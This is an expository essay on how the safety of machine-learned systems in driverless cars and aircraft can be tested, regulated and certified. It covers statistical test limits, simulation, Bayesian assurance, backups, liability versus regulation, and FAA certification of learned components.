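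One example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator writes a list of safe and dangerous requests, and the toy sorts them all correctly. But every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help", and the model may have learned to react to that word alone. If so, it would give bomb-making instructions to a child who asked for them without using that word.

This is a good argument against extrapolating beyond the conditions of a test, but a weaker one against testing itself. The derivation of 3/*n* uses no causal theory and requires only that the test cases be a random sample of what the system will meet in use. If the regulator had drawn 30,000 requests at random from real conversations with children, a toy that relied on the word "help" would very likely have failed some of them.

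Stanovsky and colleagues reply that developers keep adjusting their models until they pass, and so end up fitting the quirks of the benchmark. This happens, and it rules out any test set that a developer can use repeatedly. An assessor could avoid the problem by drawing a fresh sample for each version and using it once, though that is expensive. But no assessor can draw a random sample of next year's conditions. A crash engineer can use theory to reason about a speed that nobody tested, but an assessor of the braking network has no comparable theory for a scene that nobody recorded.

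They would forbid deep learning from acting alone wherever a malfunction would be too serious, and would require a human to oversee and take responsibility for each decision. That may suit software that advises a doctor, but it amounts to a ban on deep learning in emergency braking, where a human has no time to approve anything.

### Simulation

Developers can simulate miles when real ones would take too long to drive. By 2020 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on public roads, according to a paper published that year by Zhao and colleagues. If simulated miles were as good evidence as real ones, billions of them would satisfy the 3/*n* rule even for deaths.

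Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but that doubt had shifted to other parts of the testing. Testers must now trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each simulated outcome was a failure. For example, a billion simulated miles cannot show how a system handles reflective sheets if the simulator doesn't include them.

Most developers concentrate on simulating difficult scenes, such as a child stepping out from behind a bus, rather than long stretches of ordinary driving. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that there is no agreed point at which to stop this kind of testing, and that passing every scene on a list does not give a failure rate. Finding more bugs may not make a car much safer either. In an old study of large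 IBM systems, many bugs were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix hundreds of those and still leave one that causes a crash every five years.

Testers could estimate a failure rate from scenario tests if they knew how often each kind of scene occurs in traffic, since they could then weight the results by frequency. They can measure this for common scenes, but mostly have to guess for the rare scenes that kill people. Simulation is therefore useful for finding faults but gives only weak evidence that few remain.

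### Counting crashes and near misses

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers in reply to the RAND report, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which are much rarer. Driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that stop most crashes from killing anyone, so a lower crash rate should mean fewer deaths. Bishop estimated that the test would take about a million miles of driving, which a hundred cars could do in a year.

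Kalra and Paddock's own figures support much of this:

| What the test counts | Failure-free miles to show the cars are no worse than human drivers | Miles to show they are 20% better |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A company with a large test fleet can drive those distances, at least the ones needed to show that its cars are no worse than human drivers. Inferring a death rate from a crash rate is less reliable, because it assumes that a machine's crashes are about as severe as a person's. A network that avoids nearly every bump in a car park but doesn't brake for some road workers would have a low crash rate but a high death rate. Because seat belts and airbags protect only the people inside the car, a low crash rate is good evidence that passengers are safe but weaker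 evidence that everyone else is.

Near misses are even more plentiful. They are usually measured by the disengagement rate, which is how often the test car's system hands control to the safety driver or the driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues (2020) reject this rate as a safety measure. Nervous drivers take over unnecessarily, and some dangerous moments go unnoticed. As the car improves, its driver also tends to trust it more and watch it less, so the rate can fall partly because drivers miss more of the car's mistakes. A company whose licence depends on the rate also has a reason to tell drivers to wait before taking over.

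Safety assessments would be more reliable if records distinguished between types of error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either lets a car proceed or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions and four errors: two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't show whether all four were missed dangers, and they show that even deliberately cautious calculations from such a log can dangerously overestimate safety. When the monitor intervenes, someone must also work out what would have happened without the intervention, because a safe stop doesn't show that stopping was necessary. Near misses are most useful for identifying what could lead to an accident, and much less useful for calculating how often accidents will happen.

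### Adding what engineers already believe

The 3/*n* rule uses nothing known about a car before its test, which seems wasteful if its engineers have spent years verifying the design. An assessor can include such knowledge through Bayesian inference, by giving each possible failure rate a probability before the test and revising those probabilities as evidence comes in. But the assessor has to supply a complete set of starting probabilities, most of them guesses, and these guesses can determine the result when the test produces no failures.

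*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a way to avoid this. The assessor states only a partial belief that the evidence can justify, and then calculates with the least favourable starting probabilities that fit it. Zhao and colleagues (2020) worked through a case using the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that the car is a hundred times safer than that. In the least favourable case, the other 10% of the probability belongs to a car just bad enough to miss the human standard. The calculation then has four steps:

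1. The starting odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the good car. For 95% confidence they need to reach 19 to 1.
2. Over 69 million miles, the good car has about a 99% chance of killing nobody.
3. Over the same distance, the bad car has about a 47% chance of killing nobody.
4. A clean record is therefore about 2.1 times as likely from the good car, and 9 multiplied by 2.1 is 19.

The car needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million by the ordinary method. But an assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million. Deaths during the test also greatly increase the miles required. In an example with 43 deaths, supporting a claim that the car's death rate is 20% below the human rate takes about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by the ordinary method.

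The method's result depends on the evidence for the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, proved as good as their designers intended. Learned driving systems have almost no such record. Confirming by the 3/*n* rule that even one earlier car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. The method is a sound way to use strong evidence that engineers already have, but it doesn't supply that evidence.

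How much more driving an update needs depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the previous version. Suppose the first version has driven its 69 million miles and the company releases a second. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the strong starting belief was about the old version, and an assessor who is only 80% sure that the new one is no worse can apply only part of that belief to it. A company that retrains its network every month would struggle to drive even 19 million miles between releases.

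### Independent backups

Engineers can also estimate how often two systems will fail together by multiplying their separate failure rates. If the braking network fails in 1 in 10,000 encounters and a separate backup fails in 1 in 1,000, both fail together in 1 in 10 million, provided that their failures are independent. Testers could measure each rate with a few thousand or tens of thousands of trials, instead of the 30 million needed to test the pair directly.

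Multiplying the failure rates of a network and its backup gives the failure rate of the pair only if the two fail independently, and they may not. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat the next. Suppose a network fails in 1 in 10,000 encounters and its backup in 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure in 1 in 10 million encounters, but if the backup fails in 1 in 10 of the scenes that defeat the network, the pair fails in 1 in 100,000, a hundred times more often. Testing cannot establish whether very reliable systems fail independently.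 Butler and Finelli describe a pair of versions that fail together a thousand times more often than independence predicts, yet would probably show no joint failure in a century of testing.

A backup that works on a different principle is more promising. A simple radar brake that stops the car for any large object ahead contains no machine learning, so engineers can check it against a specification by ordinary methods. Salako and Muhammad describe a common arrangement in which one channel drives, another checks it, and a third brings the car to a safe stop. Such a backup is probably the best source of the strong starting belief that conservative Bayesian inference needs. A backup that relies on stopping works less well where stopping is dangerous, and is of little use to an aircraft in flight.

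A human can also be the main safeguard. Pai discusses a learned system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. Because the pilots are already watching for signs, a missed warning counts as a minor failure, and the learned part is allowed to fail about 2 times in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, 15,000 trials without a failure would support that failure rate. The role an engineer gives a learned component can therefore determine whether it can be tested adequately.

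### Limits on where the system operates

A narrow operational design domain makes testing easier. Testers can sample a single campus or mine much more thoroughly than a country, and low speeds make most failures less harmful, so a higher failure rate may be acceptable. For a vehicle in a restricted industrial or farm setting, Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider a claim of no more than one failure per thousand miles. A small company could test this claim, because it takes 3,000 miles under the 3/*n* rule and fewer than 1,000 under their method if the assessor starts with strong confidence in the design.

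Test evidence applies only within the operating limits it covers, and companies usually want to widen them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of the old evidence still counts when conditions change. In its example, a car that has driven in a city through the winter will now drive there, unchanged, in summer, when fewer scenes are dangerous. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse, but 1,000 failure-free winter scenes replace only about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter driving soon makes almost no difference. A move from summer to winter, or from quiet suburbs to a city centre, would justify less confidence that the new conditions are no worse, and so would save less testing.

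### Evidence that only use can supply

Of these replies, limits on operation and simple backups do the most to make a safety claim provable in advance, partly by narrowing the claim. None of them lets a company prove before release that a car on open roads kills fewer people than human drivers do, so a regulator who insisted on that proof would in effect ban the car. A regulator can still require a great deal before release, including a measured failure rate for common scenes, a verified backup, a narrow operational design domain and a crash rate from supervised driving. The remaining evidence has to come from use, and the people who share the road with the system bear the risk while that evidence is gathered.

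Larger fleets produce this evidence faster. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, the imagined fleet of 200 taxis would need more than 27 years to cover 275 million miles, while 10,000 taxis would need less than seven months. But a hidden fault would also hurt people fifty times as fast in the larger fleet. Salako and Muhammad summarise one answer, a form of staged release that its inventors call "confidence bootstrapping". The operator expands the fleet only after failure-free use has raised the minimum level of safety it can justify claiming. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommend pilot schemes and rules with scheduled reviews. Littlewood and Strigini add that a regulator may choose to accept a weaker standard in the early years, but should say openly that this is a social and political decision rather than stretch the technical evidence to justify it.

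Regulators can also set the terms of a later review before use begins. Suppose a regulator announces that it will suspend a fleet at the second death within its first 50 million miles. A fleet ten times as dangerous as human drivers would be suspended about 97% of the time, and one exactly as safe as human drivers about 10% of the time. This rule is a useful safeguard against a disaster and doesn't require waiting for 275 million miles. But it often misses a modest increase in risk, because a fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would avoid suspension about 70% of the time.

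## Checking before use or waiting for harm: the economic and legal theory

A regulator who cannot get proof of safety in advance must still decide how much to check before use and how much to leave until after someone is hurt. Economists developed much of the theory decades ago, with factories and restaurants in mind, by comparing two ways to control a dangerous activity. Under *regulation*, an authority sets a standard that people must meet whether or not they have harmed anyone. Under *liability*, people must compensate those they injure.

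Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published as a journal article in 1984) sets out the standard comparison of the two methods. Which method works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

Liability is a form of accident-triggered review, but it can also prevent accidents, because people who expect to pay for harm have a reason to avoid causing it. Shavell's later paper, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012), gives the example of a restaurant that, without sprinklers, has a 4% chance of a fire that does $100,000 of harm. Sprinklers cost $2,000 and cut the chance to 1%. Under the *negligence rule*, courts award damages only against people who took too little care. An owner without sprinklers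 would therefore owe $4,000 in damages on average, while an owner with them pays only the $2,000 for installation, so a sensible owner installs them even without an inspection.

### Who knows, who can pay and who gets sued

Liability leaves decisions about safety to the people who know the activity best. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how that harm varies across companies. The regulator therefore has to set a single standard, and the best one suits the average company. Safer companies then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. A rule requiring 1,000 hours of tests near roadworks would be wasteful for a driverless taxi fleet that never leaves a retirement village, and perhaps inadequate for one that serves building sites.

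The developer of a learned system usually knows far more than the regulator about its training data and test results. But the developer of the imagined braking network didn't know about reflective sheets, and the threat of a lawsuit cannot make a company guard against something it has never thought of. Shavell extends the model to cases where the regulator knows something about the danger that the companies do not. If the companies underestimate the danger, the regulator can then set a standard that corrects for this. An authority that receives incident reports from ten car makers might have such knowledge, because it could see the same fault in several makers' cars.

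The next two considerations weaken the threat of a lawsuit. In the model, a company that worries only about lawsuits chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *q* is the chance that the victim sues, *h* is the harm and *y* is everything the company owns. Society would prefer the company to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. Suppose a start-up worth £10 million runs an automated minibus that could do £40 million of harm in one crash, and victims sue half the time. The start-up will spend on safety as if the crash would cost £5 million, an eighth of the real figure.

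Large car and technology companies can pay for most individual crashes. But one faulty update can reach a whole fleet overnight, so even a large company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Compulsory insurance helps if insurers can tell how careful a company is and charge accordingly. If they cannot, insured companies tend to take less care than they should, according to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008). It is probably harder for an insurer to judge whether engineers tested a neural network properly than to check a driver's convictions.

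Whether victims sue depends on how the system is used. A car crash leaves a damaged vehicle and usually a data log, so the victim knows whom to blame. A patient may never learn that software missed a tumour, and one who does would have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped. Courts can compensate for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If only one such patient in four wins a case, damages of four times the harm would restore the developer's incentive to prevent harm, provided the developer can pay.

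### The cost of checking

Review after accidents is cheap because courts examine only cases where something went wrong. Suppose it costs $500 to verify that a restaurant has sprinklers. An inspector who visits every restaurant spends that amount on each. A court investigates only after a fire, which happens at 1% of restaurants with sprinklers, so its average cost is $5 per restaurant. Inspecting a random sample costs less than inspecting every restaurant, but Shavell shows that it still costs more than court review, because sprinklers reduce the number of fires to investigate but not the number of inspections needed to make owners install them.

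Courts can therefore afford to look in more detail. In the example, requiring sprinklers through regulation is worthwhile only if a check costs less than $1,000, but a court could spend up to $100,000 on each investigation. These figures assume that courts and inspectors make no mistakes and that checking costs the same after a fire as before it. Shavell accepts that neither is realistic. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people, because legal and other costs average a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

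Every restaurant needs its own inspection, but a single assessment can cover 100,000 cars running the same network. If that assessment costs £5 million, the cost is £50 per car. If the developer retrains the network every month and each version needs a full assessment, the cost rises to £600 per car per year. Checking before use is therefore much more affordable for a learned system that rarely changes than for one that changes often.

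The four considerations together leave a large role for liability when a rich company's cars cause crashes that everyone can see. They favour prior checks for a start-up that could not pay for the harm it caused, or for diagnostic software whose victims may never know that it harmed them. Shavell thought society already broadly followed this logic, using liability for ordinary accidents and regulation for serious hazards to health and the environment.

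Using both regulation and liability is usually best. In Shavell's model, the regulator can then set a lower minimum standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If companies have few assets or rarely face suits, liability adds nothing and safety depends on the standard alone.

Lawyers disagree about whether a company that met the standard should still be liable. Shavell says it should, because regulators cannot afford to examine as many aspects of its behaviour as a court can. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make errors and unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from doing useful things. They would reduce the penalties for compliant companies in some situations and exempt them from liability in others. Courts may well make errors about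 learned systems, since nobody has settled what careful training looks like. But a regulator that approved the braking network would have missed the reflective sheets too, and full immunity would remove the developer's financial reason to keep looking for such faults.

### A check between training and use

In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) separate two decisions that the older comparison tends to merge: which stage of a system's life a rule covers, and when somebody checks that the company obeyed it. They distinguish three stages: before training, after training but before deployment, and after deployment.

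A rule about the braking network could apply at any of these stages. It could require the training data to include road workers, require the finished network to brake for 999 of 1,000 workers in test scenes, or limit injuries per million kilometres on the road. An authority can check compliance with each rule at the stage it covers or later. For example, it could require road workers in the training data but check the data only after a crash.

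The middle stage is unusual because a trained network is a mathematical object, which an assessor can run through a million scenes before it is installed in any car. Every car then gets an identical copy. A driving examiner can watch a learner for less than an hour, and nobody can specify how that person will drive over the next ten years. Gillis and colleagues compare testing the network with certifying a new car model before production, though in the United States manufacturers certify their own models.

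They illustrate the choices with a lender that trains a model to approve loans. The lender always prefers to lend generously. The regulator wants generous lending in good times and cautious lending in bad times, when borrowers cannot repay. A quarter of the time, the training data show that bad times are certain. Otherwise, the chance of good times is two in three. The scores below are in arbitrary units.

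| What the regulator does | Regulator's average score | Lender's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 |
| Bans generous lending before training | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavily punishes every bad outcome | 2 | 2.5 |
| Audits the trained model before use | 2.75 minus the cost of an audit | 3.75 |
| Audits the model only after a bad outcome | 2.75 minus a quarter of the cost of an audit | 3.75 |

The ban prevents generous lending even when the data support it. Heavy punishment has the same effect, because a lender that made a reasonable decision could still be punished for bad luck. An audit lets the regulator judge the decision by what the lender knew at the time. The cheapest arrangement is to audit only after a bad outcome, which happens a quarter of the time.

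That last result should be applied with care when the bad outcome is a death. In the example, the lender makes the same loans under both kinds of audit because it anticipates the later one and can afford the punishment. A company that has misunderstood its own system, or expects to be bankrupt by the time of the audit, would release a dangerous model anyway. An audit before use could stop the release, but a later one could only establish what went wrong.

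A pre-use audit also has to examine the behavior that the developer and the regulator disagree about. Regulators often cannot follow a large network in detail, so they have to rely on a simplified description. Gillis and colleagues show that such a description is useless if it separates precise lending rules from imprecise ones but groups generous lending with cautious lending, since that is the difference the lender and the regulator disagree about. Similarly, the braking network's average accuracy would give an authority little information about how well it brakes for road workers. One remedy is a stress test, in which the authority runs the model under conditions that the developer did not know about during training.

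### Where licensing fits badly

The strictest form of prior check is the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to new medicines. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call it *approval regulation*. The government requires a minimum set of experiments and grants a licence based at least partly on the results. Its main strength is that companies must produce evidence they might otherwise never collect, because they cannot sell the product without it.

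Carpenter and Ezell considered this approach for the most advanced general-purpose AI models and found that it fits badly in several ways. A medicine is a fixed substance, but a developer can alter a model after approval, and others can build it into products that behave differently, so it is hard to say what the licence covers. Nobody can list all the harms of a general-purpose model in advance or estimate their probabilities, which makes it hard to design an experiment, because an experiment has to measure specific outcomes. Some harms could also spread well beyond the people using the model. Several companies may share the work of training, adapting and running a model, so no single applicant controls the result.

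These objections apply less to a safety-critical application with a narrow purpose. A braking network fixed for one car model is a definable product, with an obvious harm to measure and a maker who controls it. Approval regulation fits less well if the company retrains the network every month, or if a hospital uses a general-purpose model to read scans. Carpenter and Ezell expect better testing methods and experience with other forms of AI regulation to solve some of the problems, and they do not reject approval regulation for AI altogether.

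### Too early to know, too late to change

*The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a dilemma in regulating new technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of the book's examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

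Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that people can easily correct, instead of trying to predict better. Software partly suits this remedy, since a company can disable a feature in every car overnight. But the institutions that use the software are harder to restore. A hospital that replaces half the staff who read its scans with a machine-learning system cannot switch the system off if those staff have retired and nobody has trained new ones.

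In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) conclude that liability should be the main way to regulate AI. They were criticising the late-2023 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which demanded training data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". They object that nobody can meet this standard, partly because data go out of date. They also doubt the requirement for human oversight, since people are slow and bad outcomes can be too rare to notice in a sample. They think detailed rules set in advance would encourage companies to find ways around them, while the prospect of liability would make companies keep track of their data and learn how to correct their systems.

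They divide liability by the source of the problem. If a country redesigns its number plates, the developer of a plate-reading camera should be liable for failing to update it. If someone enters a car park with a fake plate, the car park's operator should be liable for the loss. For a system that keeps changing in use, developer and operator should share liability for deliberate manipulation, since either might be able to prevent it.

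The criticism of the data rules is convincing, but the case for relying on liability is weaker where people can die. Kretschmer and colleagues would require companies to correct unlawful outcomes quickly. That works when a search engine returns a libel, but it is too late once a pedestrian has been killed. They also say little about developers who cannot pay for the harm they cause, one of Shavell's main reasons for regulating. They accept, however, that society may want to prohibit some AI systems in advance, and that others may carry risks as unacceptable as those of nuclear technology.

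### When a check is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when checking before use pays. It is an illustration with invented numbers. A check is worthwhile if

Testing a machine-learning system before use is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected benefit lost to delay plus the cost of the test. The expected harm prevented is the chance that the system is unsafe, multiplied by the chance that the test finds the fault and by the harm the system would do before anyone detected the fault in use. The expected benefit lost is the chance that the system is safe, multiplied by the benefit people would miss during the delay.

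The calculation assumes that a safe system always passes, that the developer repairs or abandons any system that fails, and that an unsafe system has negligible benefits. It values each death at £2 million and counts a pound of harm equally, whoever suffers it. The table compares a parking feature that may bump into things, a fault drivers would notice within days, with a flight-control update that might cause two crashes, killing 400 people, before investigators found the cause.

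| | Parking feature | Flight-control update |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the system is unsafe | 20% | 2% |
| Chance the test finds the fault | 90% | 50% |
| Harm before detection in use | £1 million | £800 million |
| Benefit lost during the delay, if safe | £10 million | £3 million |
| Cost of the test | £2 million | £2 million |
| Average harm avoided by checking | £0.18 million | £8 million |
| Average cost of checking | £10 million | £4.94 million |

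The long check is a waste of money for the parking feature. A week's trial might still be worthwhile, because faults that drivers notice quickly are also easy to find in a test. If the trial costs £50,000 and the delay loses £100,000 of benefit, checking costs £130,000 on average and avoids £180,000 of harm.

Checking the flight-control update pays even though the update is ten times less likely to be unsafe. But this result depends on the test having at least a 31% chance of finding the fault, and testing is worst at finding rare faults. If the chance is only 10%, the check avoids just £1.6 million of harm and isn't worth its cost. An authority that wants to prevent rare disasters should therefore use whatever method best finds such faults, which may be a review of the design or of the backup rather than more hours of operation. The result depends just as much on the chance that the update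 is unsafe, which nobody knows precisely. If that chance is 1% instead of 2%, the check no longer pays.

A company may also decide differently from society. If the maker of the update could pay at most £100 million, it would value the harm avoided at £1 million and skip a test that society would want.

### Lives lost by waiting

For automated cars, the benefit lost during a delay can be measured in lives. *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017), compared the effects of allowing automated cars onto the US market once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. It compared these policies across hundreds of possible futures, varying how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. Releasing the cars at 10% saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of these futures in the short term and in all of them in the long term.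 In some, the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

Very little of that gain comes from the first cars. If 35,000 people die on the roads each year and cars that are 10% safer do a tenth of the driving, those cars save about 350 lives a year. The large estimates depend on the assumptions that an earlier start leads to earlier widespread use and that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road.

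Both assumptions are plausible but open to challenge. A bad crash could cause a public backlash that slows adoption, so early release might lead to more deaths in the long run. Developers can also learn from supervised test fleets and simulations, so some of the improvement would happen without selling cars to the public. A hidden fault could affect every car at once, unlike a human driver's mistake. The study also assumes that the cars really are 10% safer, whereas a real authority would have only the maker's unconfirmed estimate. The study is therefore a good argument against waiting for near-perfect cars, but a much weaker one for releasing cars whose advantage is still unproven.

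### Who gets the blame

An authority can err by approving a dangerous system or by delaying a safe one. When it approves a dangerous system, the victims can be identified, and their families can ask an official why it was approved. Delaying a safe system also leads to deaths, but nobody can tell which people would have lived. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to ask for more evidence, even when waiting causes more deaths. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise the approval of new drugs, but that he could not find a single investigation of a failure to approve one.

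Evidence from medicine suggests that the bias depends on the case. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what risk of approving an ineffective drug would do the least harm overall. Trials usually limit this risk to 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best limit was about ten times higher, so the usual rule was much too cautious. For prostate cancer, the best limit was about half the usual one.

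People harmed by a delay in approval can sometimes campaign against it. In the late 1980s, AIDS patients and their supporters protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency did speed up its procedures. The pedestrians whom a safer car would save cannot organise in this way, because nobody can tell in advance who they are. An authority could partly make up for this by publishing, with each decision to wait, an estimate of how many deaths the delay will cause.

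Makers have an incentive to release too soon. A company that releases its car a year early gains a year's sales and may get ahead of its competitors, while strangers bear part of the risk. If the car turns out to be dangerous, the company may escape some lawsuits and cannot lose more than it owns. Its investors have already paid for the development, and every month of further testing delays their return. A company with a valuable reputation may be more careful, since one widely reported death can damage sales of its other products. A start-up that will run out of money in six months has much less to lose by releasing early.

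## Aviation: why learned components enter aircraft slowly

Nobody may fit new equipment to a passenger aircraft until an authority such as the FAA or EASA accepts the design, and learned components have had great difficulty gaining that acceptance. According to *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024), commercial aircraft carried no AI components in late 2024, even in their entertainment systems.

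Manufacturers want to use learned components in aircraft. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists uses under study, including spotting other aircraft in camera images and detecting obstacles on a drone's landing pad. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) notes that conventional engineering cannot readily solve some of these problems, such as seeing in poor visibility.

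### How an aircraft function gets approved

Engineers start the approval process by considering each way the function could fail and putting each failure into one of five classes according to its effect. Luettig and colleagues did this for a small neural network that recognises which kind of light is connected to an aircraft computer. If the network gets the colour of a cabin light wrong, there is no effect on safety. If it reports a dead emergency light as working, the failure is major. If it mistakes some other device for a light and powers it, the device could catch fire, which is catastrophic.

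The worst class normally determines the component's *design assurance level*, which sets how much evidence the maker must produce. For software, most makers follow DO-178C, a standard published in 2011.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives to meet | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (usually the loss of the aircraft) | A | 71 | Every condition in every decision, each shown to matter by itself |
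| Hazardous (a few people killed or badly hurt) | B | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| Major (a much heavier workload for the crew, perhaps injuries) | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor (a slight nuisance) | D | 26 | No set amount |
| No safety effect | E | 0 | None |

The maker then breaks the function down into finer and finer requirements until a programmer can write code from them. Take a device that warns pilots about nearby aircraft:

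1. The aircraft must warn its pilot of conflicting traffic in time to avoid it.
2. The device must sound a warning when another aircraft is less than 40 seconds away.
3. The software must divide the distance by the closing speed and set a warning flag if the answer is below 40.
4. A few lines of code do this.
5. Testers try 39 seconds and 41 seconds.

A reviewer can trace any line of code up to the requirement it serves, or trace a requirement down to the test that would expose a mistake. Code that serves no requirement has to be removed or justified, which should keep unrequested functions out of the aircraft.

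### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Before the device can time an approaching aircraft, it has to find one in the camera image. Engineers can write a requirement for the whole device, such as "report any aircraft at least ten pixels wide". They should then write requirements precise enough to program from, but they can't do this for the network because training sets its numbers, called weights. One weight might be −0.0312, and nobody can explain why that value follows from the ten-pixel requirement.

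Conventional methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a design. According to the FAA, they fail for machine learning at the step where high-level requirements are turned into detailed ones. The model's weights take the place of the detailed requirements, and the designer cannot derive them from the high-level requirements or show that they cover everything those requirements demand. The FAA concedes in its 2024 roadmap that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI.

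Engineers can check the code that multiplies and adds a network's weights as strictly as any other code. They can therefore prove that the aircraft runs exactly the network that training produced, but this proof doesn't show whether the network will detect a grey aircraft against a grey cloud.

Two other checks are also less useful for neural networks. Code-coverage rules are meant to expose parts of a program that the tests never reached, but a network's program is mostly a short loop of arithmetic, and a single photograph may run nearly every line of it. Engineers also normally list the ways each part could fail and trace the consequences. The FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance, so the list could omit the most important failures.

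### What was learned in ACAS X

The FAA cites ACAS X, a family of systems that direct pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, as its example of machine learning that has already reached a safety standard. Engineers designed the logic of its predecessor, TCAS, around particular scenarios. The FAA describes the replacement as "weighted risk models developed through machine learning", which is only loosely true.

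Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, who developed ACAS X for the FAA, started from a probability model of how two aircraft might move over the next few seconds. They assigned a very large penalty to a near-collision and smaller penalties to disturbing the pilot or reversing an earlier instruction. A computer then worked backwards from the moment the aircraft would be closest, calculating the expected penalty for each instruction in each situation. This technique, called dynamic programming, produces a very large table. In flight, the equipment estimates the situation, looks it up in the table and gives the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

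Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a near-collision and 20 to an alert. If the chance of a near-collision is 0.5% without an alert and 0.1% with one, the average penalty is 50 for staying silent and 30 for alerting, so the system alerts. If the chance without an alert is only 0.15%, the average penalty for staying silent is 15, which is less than the 20 for the alert alone, so the system stays silent.

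To design ACAS X, the researchers fitted statistical models of aircraft encounters to large collections of radar recordings, and used simulated encounters to test the logic and adjust the costs. But they did not train a neural network on examples of correct instructions, and the table does not change in flight. Nobody can tell the reason for a single entry in the table by looking at it, but anyone with the model and the costs can recalculate it. ACAS X therefore has something close to a specification, which the aircraft-spotting network lacks.

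The tables for ACAS Xu, a version for drones, took up so much memory that researchers later experimented with training 45 small neural networks to imitate them. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University proved that some of these networks obeyed certain safety properties for every input in a given range, and found inputs for which others broke a property. Each network had only 300 hidden units, yet some of the proofs took more than a day of computing. This kind of proof also requires a property that someone can write down in terms of distances and speeds, and "there is an aircraft in this picture" can't be written that way.

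### The FAA's policy

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems. They require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, but applicants lack an accepted way to show that learned systems comply.

The FAA's policy is to work out criteria for learned components through individual projects. It agrees on criteria for one product with the applicant in an *issue paper*, and later generalises from several of these papers. It wants companies to begin where failure matters least, such as on experimental aircraft, on small drones, or with functions whose failure would have minor effects. On a small drone, it may accept assurance level D for a system whose failure could cause a loss of control, which it would not accept on an airliner.

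The policy also distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which keep changing during use. The FAA can assess a learned system once before use and then monitor it like other equipment, though each retrained version needs its own assurance. For a learning system, assessors would have to judge the learning process instead of any one version. In July 2024 the FAA thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It expected learning systems to remain a research topic for more than three years and gave them lower priority.

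The designer remains responsible and must also specify which duties belong to people and which to the equipment. That responsibility includes fixing unfair performance. In the FAA's example, software that monitors pilots' health works better for some ethnic groups than for others, which is a safety problem because the system must work for every pilot.

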